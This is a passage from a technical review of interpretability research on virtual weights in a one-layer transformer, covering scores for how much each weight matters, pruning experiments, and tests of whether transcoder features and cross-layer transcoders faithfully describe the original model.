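Here a is the list of changes the weight makes to the logits, and p is the list of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Half the variance approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

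A weight w that leads into the logits changes only one of them. If the source has activation s, the change is sw, and the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where p is now the probability of that one token. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the token is very unlikely or almost certain, because in both cases a change to its logit hardly moves any probability.

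Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into the logits it has an exact formula:

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(the token is correct)]

For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative. It measures how much removing the weight lowers the loss by freeing probability for all the other tokens. The last term measures how much removing it raises the loss, which happens only where the token was the right answer.

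For example, two weights might both have a source activation of 1. The first has size 3 and points to a token that has a probability of one in a million and is never correct. The second has size 1 and points to a token that has a probability of 0.2 and is correct a fifth of the time.

| | Weight of 3 to a token that is never correct | Weight of 1 to a token that is correct a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
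| Effectiveness | ½ × 9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000045 | ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | log(1 − 0.000001 × 0.95) = −0.00000095 | log(1 − 0.2 × 0.632) + 0.2 = 0.065 |

The smaller weight has about 18,000 times the effect of the larger one, and it is helpful, while the larger one is very slightly harmful. The numbers in the table are for a single token on which the source is active. The study's scores are averages over all tokens, so if the source appears once in 10,000 tokens, the scores of both weights shrink by a factor of 10,000. Averaging doesn't affect comparisons between weights from the same source, but it puts a rare word's weights far down a ranking of the whole model.

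The two measures are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Suppose the model gives a token the probability p whenever the source is active, and the token is actually correct in a share q of those cases. Rearranging the formula gives

helpfulness = exact KL divergence + sw × (q − p)

The KL divergence can't be negative, so a positive weight is harmful only if the model overestimates the token's probability where the weight acts. The model always overestimates the probability of a token that never occurs there. For the weight of 1 in the table, p and q are both 0.2, so its helpfulness of 0.065 equals the KL divergence, which the effectiveness of 0.08 estimates.

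s(q − p) is also the push that training would give to w if it could adjust w separately. Training would stop moving the weight once the average push reached zero, and no weight into the logits could then be harmful. If a weight is harmful, something must have prevented that adjustment. Turner and colleagues attribute the "utions" weight to superposition, and argue that there would be no reason for it to be large if training acted on the virtual weights directly. Unfinished training could also have contributed, because the training loss was still falling when they stopped, and the push against "utions" is weak while its probability is so low. But Olah and colleagues' toy models kept their interference weights even after full training, so a longer run probably wouldn't have removed all the interference weights here.

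### Weights that lead into features and attention

A weight into a feature affects the output indirectly. If removing the weight changes the feature's activation by Δf, every logit changes by Δf times the feature's weight to it. With v as the list of those weights,

effectiveness = ½ × average of Δf² × Varₚ(v)

Turner and colleagues compute Δf by removing the weight's contribution from the feature's input and reapplying the threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 3, its other inputs add up to 6, and one weight contributes −10. The feature is off, but without that weight its activation would be 6, so Δf is −6 and the weight gets a substantial score. ERA and TWERA, the measures based on coactivation, would give it zero. Effectiveness improves on them in this respect, but Turner and colleagues found the scores otherwise quite similar and advise readers not to make much of the change.

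QK weights are further from the output. Removing one lowers a single attention score, and the softmax then spreads the lost attention over the other positions. If a position has 50% of the attention, removing a contribution of 1 from its score leaves it with 27%. The effect on the prediction depends on how much the other positions' effects differ from those of this position, since moving attention between positions with the same effects changes nothing. The calculation is also approximate. It assumes that the shift in attention doesn't turn any feature on or off, and it isn't exact when the same token appears several times in a text.

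Calculating effectiveness takes little compute. For weights into the logits, the average in the formula doesn't contain w, so one pass through the text can build up the averages for all pairs of components. Multiplying each average by w²/2 then gives the scores. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. Weights into features take more compute because of the threshold, but only on tokens where the source is active.

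Helpfulness is just as easy to compute for weights into the logits, where the formula uses only the token's probability, the source's activation and the correct answer. The other three families have no such formula. Removing a weight into a feature may switch the feature off and change thousands of logits together, and removing a QK weight changes what the head passes on to both the features and the logits. Measuring helpfulness in these families therefore requires recomputing the later part of the model separately for each of about 210 million weights, on every token where that weight acts.

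Each of those measurements also needs a lot of text. A typical weight raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so its average effect is a small difference between two larger amounts. Turner and colleagues found that even weights that clearly helped overall often had a negative effect in a batch of 16,384 tokens. They therefore measured helpfulness only for the weights in their examples and for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the samples.

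### Size is an unreliable guide

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness solves the problem with "utions", whose weight is about a thousandth as effective as the top ones. "T" now ranks first and "E" second, and "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens are also endings in capitals that can be pronounced after "IN".

The size of these weights varies much less than their effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, while the median effectiveness is about 10,000 times smaller than the highest. Squaring the weights accounts for a factor of only about 9. Most of the rest must come from p(1 − p), which depends on how plausible the target token is when "IN" is the current token. A ranking by size leaves out this plausibility, and across the weights from "IN" it had only a weak relation to helpfulness.

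Raw weights can still be readable. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights are to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters, which the model's small vocabulary represents byte by byte. Its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-alphabet tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large weights are also very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Bricken and colleagues found a similar result for their Arabic and Hebrew features, where the real connections were clearly separated from the rest.

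The raw weights of another feature are misleading. It responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Those connections are ineffective, and any effect they do have is harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights still rank fairly high. This is because effectiveness has no sign, so a weight that often moves probability to the wrong token can score as well as one that moves it to the right token.

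The raw weights don't distinguish the Chinese feature from the French one. Someone who can read Chinese or French will notice that the Arabic tokens are out of place, but when a feature's meaning is less obvious, only measuring what the weights do would show which of the two cases applies.

### A feature that depends on inhibition

The study's clearest use of effectiveness is on a feature that is strongly active only on newlines (the character that ends a line). Its 50 strongest activations are all in blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. The feature promotes further newlines and spaces.

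The weights into this feature seem to contradict its behaviour. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if the feature counted tokens. The newline token has a small positive weight, and many other tokens have larger ones. Other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights, even though the feature is weakly active on some of them.

The position weights matter less than they appear to, because position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Across 271 texts, a rise of 1 in one input came with a fall of about 0.99 in the other. Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

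That leaves the tokens the model attends to. On both newlines and other whitespace, the heads attend to typical pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and this supplies about the same amount of input in both cases. The direct weights decide which of them activates the feature. Some invented numbers show how, for a feature with a threshold of 5:

| Current token | Surrounding text | Input through attention | Direct input | Total | Feature |
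|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | Declarations in code | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | Active |
| Other whitespace | Declarations in code | 6 | −4 | 2 | Off |
| Newline | Ordinary prose | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Off |

The attention path detects code, and negative weights from whitespace tokens stop the feature from responding to every piece of whitespace in it. The newline token's positive weight can be small, because the feature only has to avoid being inhibited on newlines. Sorting by effectiveness or by helpfulness puts these negative weights and the newline's small positive weight at the top.

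The whitespace weights inhibit the feature on tokens where it stays off, so coactivation measures miss them. The counterfactual score keeps them while still filtering out unrelated connections. Explaining the feature also took considerable work beyond ranking the weights. Turner and colleagues had to establish that the position inputs cancel and examine what the heads attend to, because a list of single weights shows neither, however well it is sorted.

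### Across the whole model

To see whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. They sampled the top of the effectiveness ranking more densely, taking about as many weights from ranks 10 to 100 as from ranks 100,000 to a million.

The least effective weights had almost no helpfulness, because a weight that doesn't change the predictions can't change the loss. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size showed such a gap in only some families.

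Turner and colleagues attribute this to training. A weight with a large effect in the wrong direction raises the loss a lot, so training pushes strongly to correct it, and only weakly to correct a weight whose effect barely reaches the output. The formula for helpfulness supports this explanation, at least for weights into the logits. The KL divergence always adds to a weight's helpfulness, and the other term can outweigh it only if the model's probabilities are badly wrong wherever the weight acts. Training is unlikely to leave such an error in place where it affects a lot of probability.

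In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones.

Turner and colleagues also removed many weights at once, starting with those that had the least effect, and tested the remaining model on new text, because measuring weights one at a time doesn't show whether the model can do without many of them together.

| Weights removed | Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
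|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability, on a geometric average, and a rise of 0.070 nats means about 7% less. Removing the smallest weights first was much worse at every level. It was also worse in each family separately, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

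This is the best evidence in the study that most of the virtual weights don't matter, because it removes more than 200 million of them together instead of adding up separate measurements. But it doesn't show that the remaining weights are real connections. The cut-off for keeping 30% of the weights is an effectiveness of about 0.00000000013. The slightly harmful weight of 3 from the worked example would be kept at that cut-off even if its source appeared only once in 10,000 tokens, and would be dropped only once 85% of the weights were removed.

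### Why so many weights remain

With 85% of its weights removed, the expanded model still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, which is roughly the original model's parameter count, the model's performance suffered badly.

A better score than effectiveness might in principle make it possible to remove more weights. To find the limit, Turner and colleagues measured how many weights are helpful, since removing a helpful weight by definition raises the loss. In the sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average.

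The 47.6% figure is not very informative by itself, because random variation in the text would make about half of the averages positive even if none of the weights had any real effect on the loss. But when Turner and colleagues counted only the weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample remained, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the one-layer model.

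A weight can also count as helpful in this statistical sense when its effect is far too small to matter, because the test uses a billion tokens per weight. Dividing the network's 4.94 nats equally among all the virtual weights would give each one about 0.000000015 nats, but the actual distribution is very unequal. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and that preserving 99% would take 13.6%.

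The description of this model can be fairly short or very long, depending on how much of the model's performance it has to account for. At 2.43%, the description would have about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. At 13.6%, it would have about 45 million. Turner and colleagues point out that even doubling the number of parameters might be worthwhile if all the resulting weights were easy to understand.

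The estimate of 2.43% could be too high or too low. It comes from roughly 190 sampled weights. A few weights in the whole model are probably far more helpful than any of these, and a random sample of this size would almost certainly miss them, so the true share could be smaller. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that the effects of single weights add up. Nobody has tested this by building the model with only those 8 million weights and measuring its loss, and choosing them would require knowing how helpful each of the 331 million weights is.

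### Whether the components are at fault

Turner and colleagues suspect that no way of scoring the weights would do much better than effectiveness, because too many weights are helpful. They also suspect that a sparse description needs components other than tokens, transcoder features and whole attention heads. The same computation can require many weights between one set of components and few between another.

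They suggest an example in which a token that ends a word makes it more likely that the next token starts a new one. If the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens of each kind, expressing this rule with weights between tokens takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights. With one component for "ends a word" and another for "starts a word", it takes a single weight between them, plus 2,000 entries to record which tokens belong to each group. A filter couldn't reduce the million weights to that single one, because it can only delete weights, and all of the million are helpful.

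This is a convincing account of how a model can be free of interference and still dense, but it remains a conjecture about this particular model, because Turner and colleagues didn't try other components and show that the number of helpful weights falls. They do have reason to suspect their components, since several of the transcoder features have more than one meaning and the four attention heads probably do too. But some of the density may be there in any set of components. Language contains many facts that follow from no general rule, such as which surname goes with which first name, and a model that has learned them needs something like a separate weight for each. The sample can't show how much of the 47.6% comes from such facts and how much comes from a few rules repeated across many weights.

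Researchers disagree about which components to use. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes from an essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argues that superposition was a misreading and that a network's own neurons are its readable parts. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings of neurons can guarantee a complete picture. Even if Cammarata is right, the "utions" weight would remain, because it involves no neurons or features, only two tokens whose vectors overlap in the residual stream.

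The two scores might be most useful for testing new components. According to Turner and colleagues, nearly all the weights in a better set would be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small number of helpful ones. Researchers could check this for any proposed set by measuring a random sample of its weights, as they did here, without having to understand any of them first.

### The limits of removing one weight at a time

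Helpfulness describes the effect of removing one weight while everything else stays the same. This can mislead when inputs cancel each other, as the position inputs to the newline feature do. Removing only the direct inputs would leave the ones that arrive through attention uncancelled, and the feature would no longer work correctly. Removing both sets would change the feature's input by little more than a small constant. The weights in each set could therefore look important when measured separately, even though the two sets together have almost no effect.

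Work on pruning, the removal of weights to make networks smaller, has met the same difficulty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) shows that adding up the scores of single weights gives only a first-order approximation of the effect of removing them all, which leaves out interactions between the weights. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) tries to include those interactions by searching for a set of weights whose joint removal has little effect on a quadratic approximation of the loss. That search is already hard for the parameters of an ordinary network, and 331 million virtual weights form about 55 quadrillion pairs.

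Virtual weights also differ from the weights that pruning usually removes, because they are products of the model's matrices. One can delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the expanded model, but no edit to the original model removes only that connection, since thousands of other virtual weights depend on the same two vectors. The scores therefore measure the effect of a change that can't be made to the original model. They can still help decide which weights belong in an explanation, but a low helpfulness score doesn't mean that training could have removed the weight.

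Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so, like ERA and TWERA, they can miss weights that matter only on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Pruning by effectiveness keeps the loss low on ordinary text, but the experiment doesn't test whether the pruned model still behaves like the original on unusual inputs.

The study is also limited to one small model. Because the model has only one layer, it has no weights from one feature to another, which make up most of the circuits in larger models. Turner and colleagues accepted this so that the components at both ends of each weight would be beyond dispute. In deeper models, interference can cancel or build up between layers in more ways, and normalisation steps would turn some of these exact formulas into approximations.

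Larger models also have more dimensions and more to store in them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) connects the advantage of larger models to their capacity, interference and how well they retain rare tasks. The shares of helpful and harmful weights measured at 256 dimensions may therefore be different in larger models. Larger models probably still have some harmful weights, since every transformer that stores more things than it has dimensions faces the same compromise.

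For models of practical size, Turner and colleagues expect that their scores can still be useful for weights into the logits. For other weights, they recommend substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses TWERA to rank the later features that a given feature connects to in a large model.

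## Intervention tests of whether the weights describe the original model

Most of the weights in Turner and colleagues' one-layer study came directly from the original model's matrices, but a weight between two transcoder features does not. Such a weight describes the replacement model by construction, so no experiment could show otherwise. To test whether it also describes the original model, researchers must change something inside the original and measure the effect.

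*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology. Researchers can learn about the original from such a substitute only if it is faithful. Matching outputs can't establish this, so Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the replacement and the original respond to perturbations.

### The same outputs by other steps

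Two programs can sort a list by different algorithms and return the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case in which a transcoder does something similar. The original model takes the absolute value of each number in a list, with two ReLU neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The transcoder learns these same units when trained on random lists that are mostly zeros. Olah then added many copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), to the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p, although the original model has no unit for p. When p made up 5% of the data, the three ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed direction, so they no longer fired on p.

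The sparsity penalty explains why, because computing p number by number takes three active features and memorising it takes only one. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the penalty's strength multiplied by p's share of the data.

In a simplified version, suppose the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that it writes its activation to all three outputs, and that the ordinary features stay off nearby. At p, each output is 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. At (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), each output is 0.7 instead of 0.9. If x₁ alone rises from 1 to 1.1, only y₁ rises in the original, but all three outputs rise by 0.1 in the transcoder. A virtual weight that starts from this feature would describe an influence that doesn't exist in the original, even though the transcoder reconstructs p perfectly.

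The Jacobian is the table of these small responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. Olah tried adding the difference between the two models' Jacobians to the training loss, estimating it with little computation from the models' responses to random vectors. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary ones stayed slightly rotated. He doesn't present it as a finished solution. A transcoder can reproduce the right Jacobian with features that have large weights but barely fire. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal in a model with superposition, because a feature spread over ten neurons disturbs whatever else those neurons represent.

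Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoders and those of the original MLPs. Features that closely copy a single neuron reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Superposition could account for some of the shortfall, but many of the other features also failed to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random seed. Of a million features in their widest transcoder, about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. A virtual weight is hard to regard as a property of the original model if the features at both ends disappear on retraining.

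*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares how well a transcoder reconstructs and how well it recovers the mechanism, using a model whose true components are known. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45°. This was much better than a sparse autoencoder's 0.465, but an error this large can still produce a nonzero virtual weight between components that aren't connected. For example, if the true vector is (1, 0) and the learned one is (0.71, 0.71), a target that reads (0, 1) has a virtual weight of 0.71 when the correct weight is 0.

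Low error in each layer also doesn't make the layers interchangeable with the original ones. The 2026 paper *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes adapters that imitate the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Adapters trained without an extra loss term, called the bridging loss, still had low error in the hidden states. But replacing some of the original layers with these adapter layers changed the output much more than it did when the adapters were trained with the bridging loss.

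### Perturbing features in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. To remove a feature, they subtracted what it writes to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, held those outputs fixed, and ran the model from the end of the range. They also froze the attention patterns.

In one experiment, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted, including influence through other features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72. In the scatter plots for three of the prompts, few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but a small measured effect,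 or the reverse.

The result supports using the graphs to decide which connections to investigate. But a rank correlation is weak evidence that the predicted sizes are right. Influence in these graphs also has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A graph could therefore score well even if it represented some excitatory effects as inhibitory.

A related experiment measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output. A feature's influence through the whole graph predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The paths through other features therefore add information beyond the activations.

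A stricter test applies the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original at a single token position, then compares the resulting changes layer by layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried random directions, encoder vectors and changes to earlier features, and consider the last the most realistic. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The difference in direction is enough to explain this error, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised error of 0.4.

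The agreement then declined from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the frozen normalisation denominators prevent the local replacement model from rescaling a perturbed stream. Larger CLTs reconstructed the original's activations better, but they seemed slightly less faithful in the direction of the changes and matched their sizes less well. Choosing a CLT by its reconstruction error might therefore lead to a less faithful one.

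The interventions on "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the most relevant to published global weights because they involve the same kinds of features as the global addition circuit. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 also suppressed the "6+9" lookup features and the features for a sum ending in 5, but mostly didn't affect the path for approximate size. The model then answered 98, which fits a last digit computed from 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, since 6+6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

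These interventions show that the two paths are largely separate and that the last digit depends on the lookup features, but they don't test the exact size of any weight. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, set them to negative values instead of zero, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They call this validation "very coarse" and say that, ideally, one should be able to predict how perturbing any feature affects any other.

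All of these experiments use graphs for particular prompts, so they test global weights only indirectly. A ranking of edges can be roughly right because the source activations are right, even if the weights are wrong. The graphs also leave out most pairs of features, including those that are never active together. Each graph also benefits from error terms, which global weights lack and which are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

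### Results that the method almost guarantees

Testing a direct weight by steering its source feature is close to circular. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 2.5 to a target. Lowering the source's activation by 2 removes twice its decoder vector from the residual stream, which lowers the target's pre-activation by 2 × 2.5 = 5. This follows from the definition of the weight, so the test would succeed even if the decoder and encoder were random vectors whose directions the original model never used.

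Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions between features. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the target reads. The informative effects are further downstream. Suppose a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Inhibiting A will automatically lower B's input, but the original model has an MLP where the replacement has B, and that MLP may not respond to the lower input by writing less along B's decoder.

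This problem makes high agreement between weights and effects hard to interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) ran 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations with three kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each intervention added a vector along the source's own decoder, and the study measured the change in the target's pre-activation. The changes agreed substantially with the edge weights, but the choice of direction probably guaranteed part of that agreement. The study tested only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so the result can't show whether pairs with small weights have small effects.

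Judging an intervention by the model's final output avoids much of the circularity. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied attribution graphs to FLUX.1, an image generator. They changed selected features, let the rest of the original model run, and asked annotators to label the images without knowing which had been altered. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of changes, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen by coactivation.

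The connections in the graph therefore seem to add something beyond coactivation, whereas rankings by TWERA leave it unclear whether connections do. But these graphs are again for particular prompts, and selecting better features doesn't show that any single weight is correct.

### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Because CLT features write to many layers, they can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph from separate transcoders for each layer contains a chain of Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph hides the chain and shows no such exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here if the original model contains that exchange.

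The two graphs imply different results for an intervention. If the later Copenhagen features depend on Denmark, suppressing Denmark halfway through the model should weaken them. In the CLT, the layer 1 features have already supplied their output to the later layers, so suppressing Denmark would have little effect on that output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages such shortcuts. Its main example is a hand-built network with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

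e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

So i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The original can't reach the answer without its second layer.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each activated for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected pairs whose inputs were equal. Together they wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A separate transcoder for the second layer can't take this shortcut, because it can read only the stream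 that reaches that layer. The one the researchers trained read e, f, g and h.

The CLT's reconstruction is perfect, but the CLT and the original model respond differently to an intervention. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. If we erase e between the two layers, the original computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but the CLT has already written 1.

The cause is the way the sparsity penalty counts decoder vectors. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature's penalty is

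tanh(c × activation × length of all its decoders joined end to end)

where c is a constant. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, so if c × activation is 1, the penalty is tanh 2 = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would cost 4 × tanh 1 = 3.05. Once a feature is active, having it write to more layers is cheap.

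This lower penalty is intended when several layers build up the same feature together, which is the situation CLTs were designed for. But the penalty is just as low when one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer turns it into something else, and nothing in the training loss separates the two cases.

The evidence that this happens in language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while separate transcoders trained together under matching conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma dictionaries came from different research groups, so other differences in training could also have contributed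 to this result.

The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders showed features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs, combined with features that promote forms of "sell". The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features and suggested that the model had memorised the sentence. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised.

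This makes it likely that the verb-list features are more than a by-product of the licence text. It doesn't show which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit, and the separate transcoders could have introduced a step that the model doesn't use. The features are also in the last few layers, where steering acts almost directly on the output, so the method almost guarantees part of the change in the next word.

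One objection to the toy example is that a single layer could compute the same function, so it may not matter that the CLT skips a step. The researchers reply that a CLT's purpose is to reveal how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction. Another objection is that faithfulness matters only if a lack of it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and that the example would be stronger if it included inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the CLT fails. The researchers consider faithfulness a stricter requirement than correct predictions, since two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

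A global weight must be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and if it describes a mechanism, it must also predict what happens when someone intervenes on that mechanism. The toy CLT fails the second requirement on an input from its training set.

The researchers would prefer to fix this by penalising the decoder for each layer separately, so that features writing to many layers no longer get a reduced penalty, but they hadn't tested this when they proposed it. In an informal trial with CLTs for Qwen 3, another developer found that it made little difference to the distribution of active features across layers.

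Other evidence on CLTs is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public CLTs, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. However, they performed no interventions, and a real feature computed jointly by several layers might not resemble a single neuron either. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs and separate transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The separate transcoders had a lower error one layer later, but in the largest models their errors accumulated slightly faster. These average scores give no obvious sign that CLTs often skip steps, but they don't rule it out.

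### A direct test of one global weight

A global weight implies the same prediction wherever its source is active, so a direct test would check that prediction on many varied prompts in the original model. For example, to test a virtual weight of 0.5 between two features, a researcher could collect several hundred passages in which the source feature is active and remove the source's contribution from each. The passages could include news, code, conversations and deliberately unusual text.

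If the source's activation is 2 on some passage, removing the source lowers the target's pre-activation by 1. The method guarantees this drop, so the test has to measure the output of the original MLP. That output should lose 1 times the target's decoder vector if the target stays above its threshold, and nothing in that direction if the target was already off. Removing the source also changes the inputs of other features in the target's layer, so the prediction has to include any whose decoders overlap with the target's.

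A plot of the measured changes against the predicted ones should have a slope near 1 for every kind of text. A slope of 1 for news and 0.2 for code would mean that the weight describes the original model only in some contexts. Pairs of features with similar coactivation but almost no virtual weight would serve as a control. If removing the source feature in these pairs had just as large an effect, the virtual weight would not explain why the prediction succeeded.

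A CLT feature needs one more check because its virtual weight adds up writes to several layers. The usual method holds the MLP outputs fixed, because one layer's output can cause the next layer's and the same effect could then be counted twice. A researcher could instead remove only the feature's earliest write and let the original model respond. If the writes to later layers also disappeared, the original model must compute them from the earliest one, and the single weight would represent a chain of steps.

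Addition would be a convenient first test. Of the 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, 200 have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. On all 200, the weight from the "6+9" lookup feature to a feature for sums ending in 5 should have the predicted effect. The published interventions on 36+59 cover one of these problems.

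## Models and decompositions trained to have few connections

Turner and colleagues could remove most of the virtual weights in their one-layer model, but tens of millions of those left still helped its predictions. Filtering can only select from the connections that training produced. Some researchers therefore train for sparsity in the replacement model, in the language model itself, or in the pieces into which they divide a model's parameters. Others change the form of a layer so that its weights are easier to read, even if there are many.

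### Masking virtual weights during training

A transcoder feature usually depends strongly on a few earlier features and weakly on thousands of others, and the weak contributions can add up. If two connections together contribute 1.0 to a feature's input and 40 others contribute 0.02 each, the 40 contribute 0.8 in total. Deleting those 40 after training could turn the feature off.

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders remove such connections during training, while the features can still adjust. Turner and colleagues describe the method as targeting interference directly. The replacement model contains a CLT for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the outputs of the attention layers. Each table V of virtual weights between two sets of features has a mask M, a table of the same size in which every entry is 0 or 1. Leaving out biases,

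target activations = σ(sum over earlier sets of (M ⊙ V) × source activations)

where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and σ is the activation function. Gradient descent can't adjust an entry that jumps between 0 and 1, so each entry has an underlying score between those values. The forward pass rounds the score, and the backward pass ignores the rounding. A penalty on the mask pushes the scores down, so a connection tends to survive only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh its cost.

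The resulting forward pass is exactly sparse because a masked connection contributes zero on every input. Two features are either connected or not, whereas a reader of an ordinary attribution graph has to decide which small edges to ignore. The mask is the same for every input, so the surviving weights, which can be negative, are global weights of the replacement model. Unlike ERA and TWERA, the mask can retain an inhibitory weight that keeps its target inactive, because removing it would make the target activate when it shouldn't.

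Training runs two forward passes. In the ordinary pass, every set of features takes the original model's activations as input. In the sparse pass, features take input only from other features. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both passes, and a further term keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one. Without the ordinary pass, the sparse one could learn to reproduce the original model's activations through steps quite different from the model's own.

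Sparsity made the reconstruction worse in an early experiment on Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. The error fell as the number of connections rose, but levelled off above that of standard dictionaries. The sparse pass omits the error terms that a local replacement model would add, so each layer receives the errors of earlier layers, even with every connection in place. Many features never activated, but this also happened in the standard dictionaries, so the mask wasn't the only cause.

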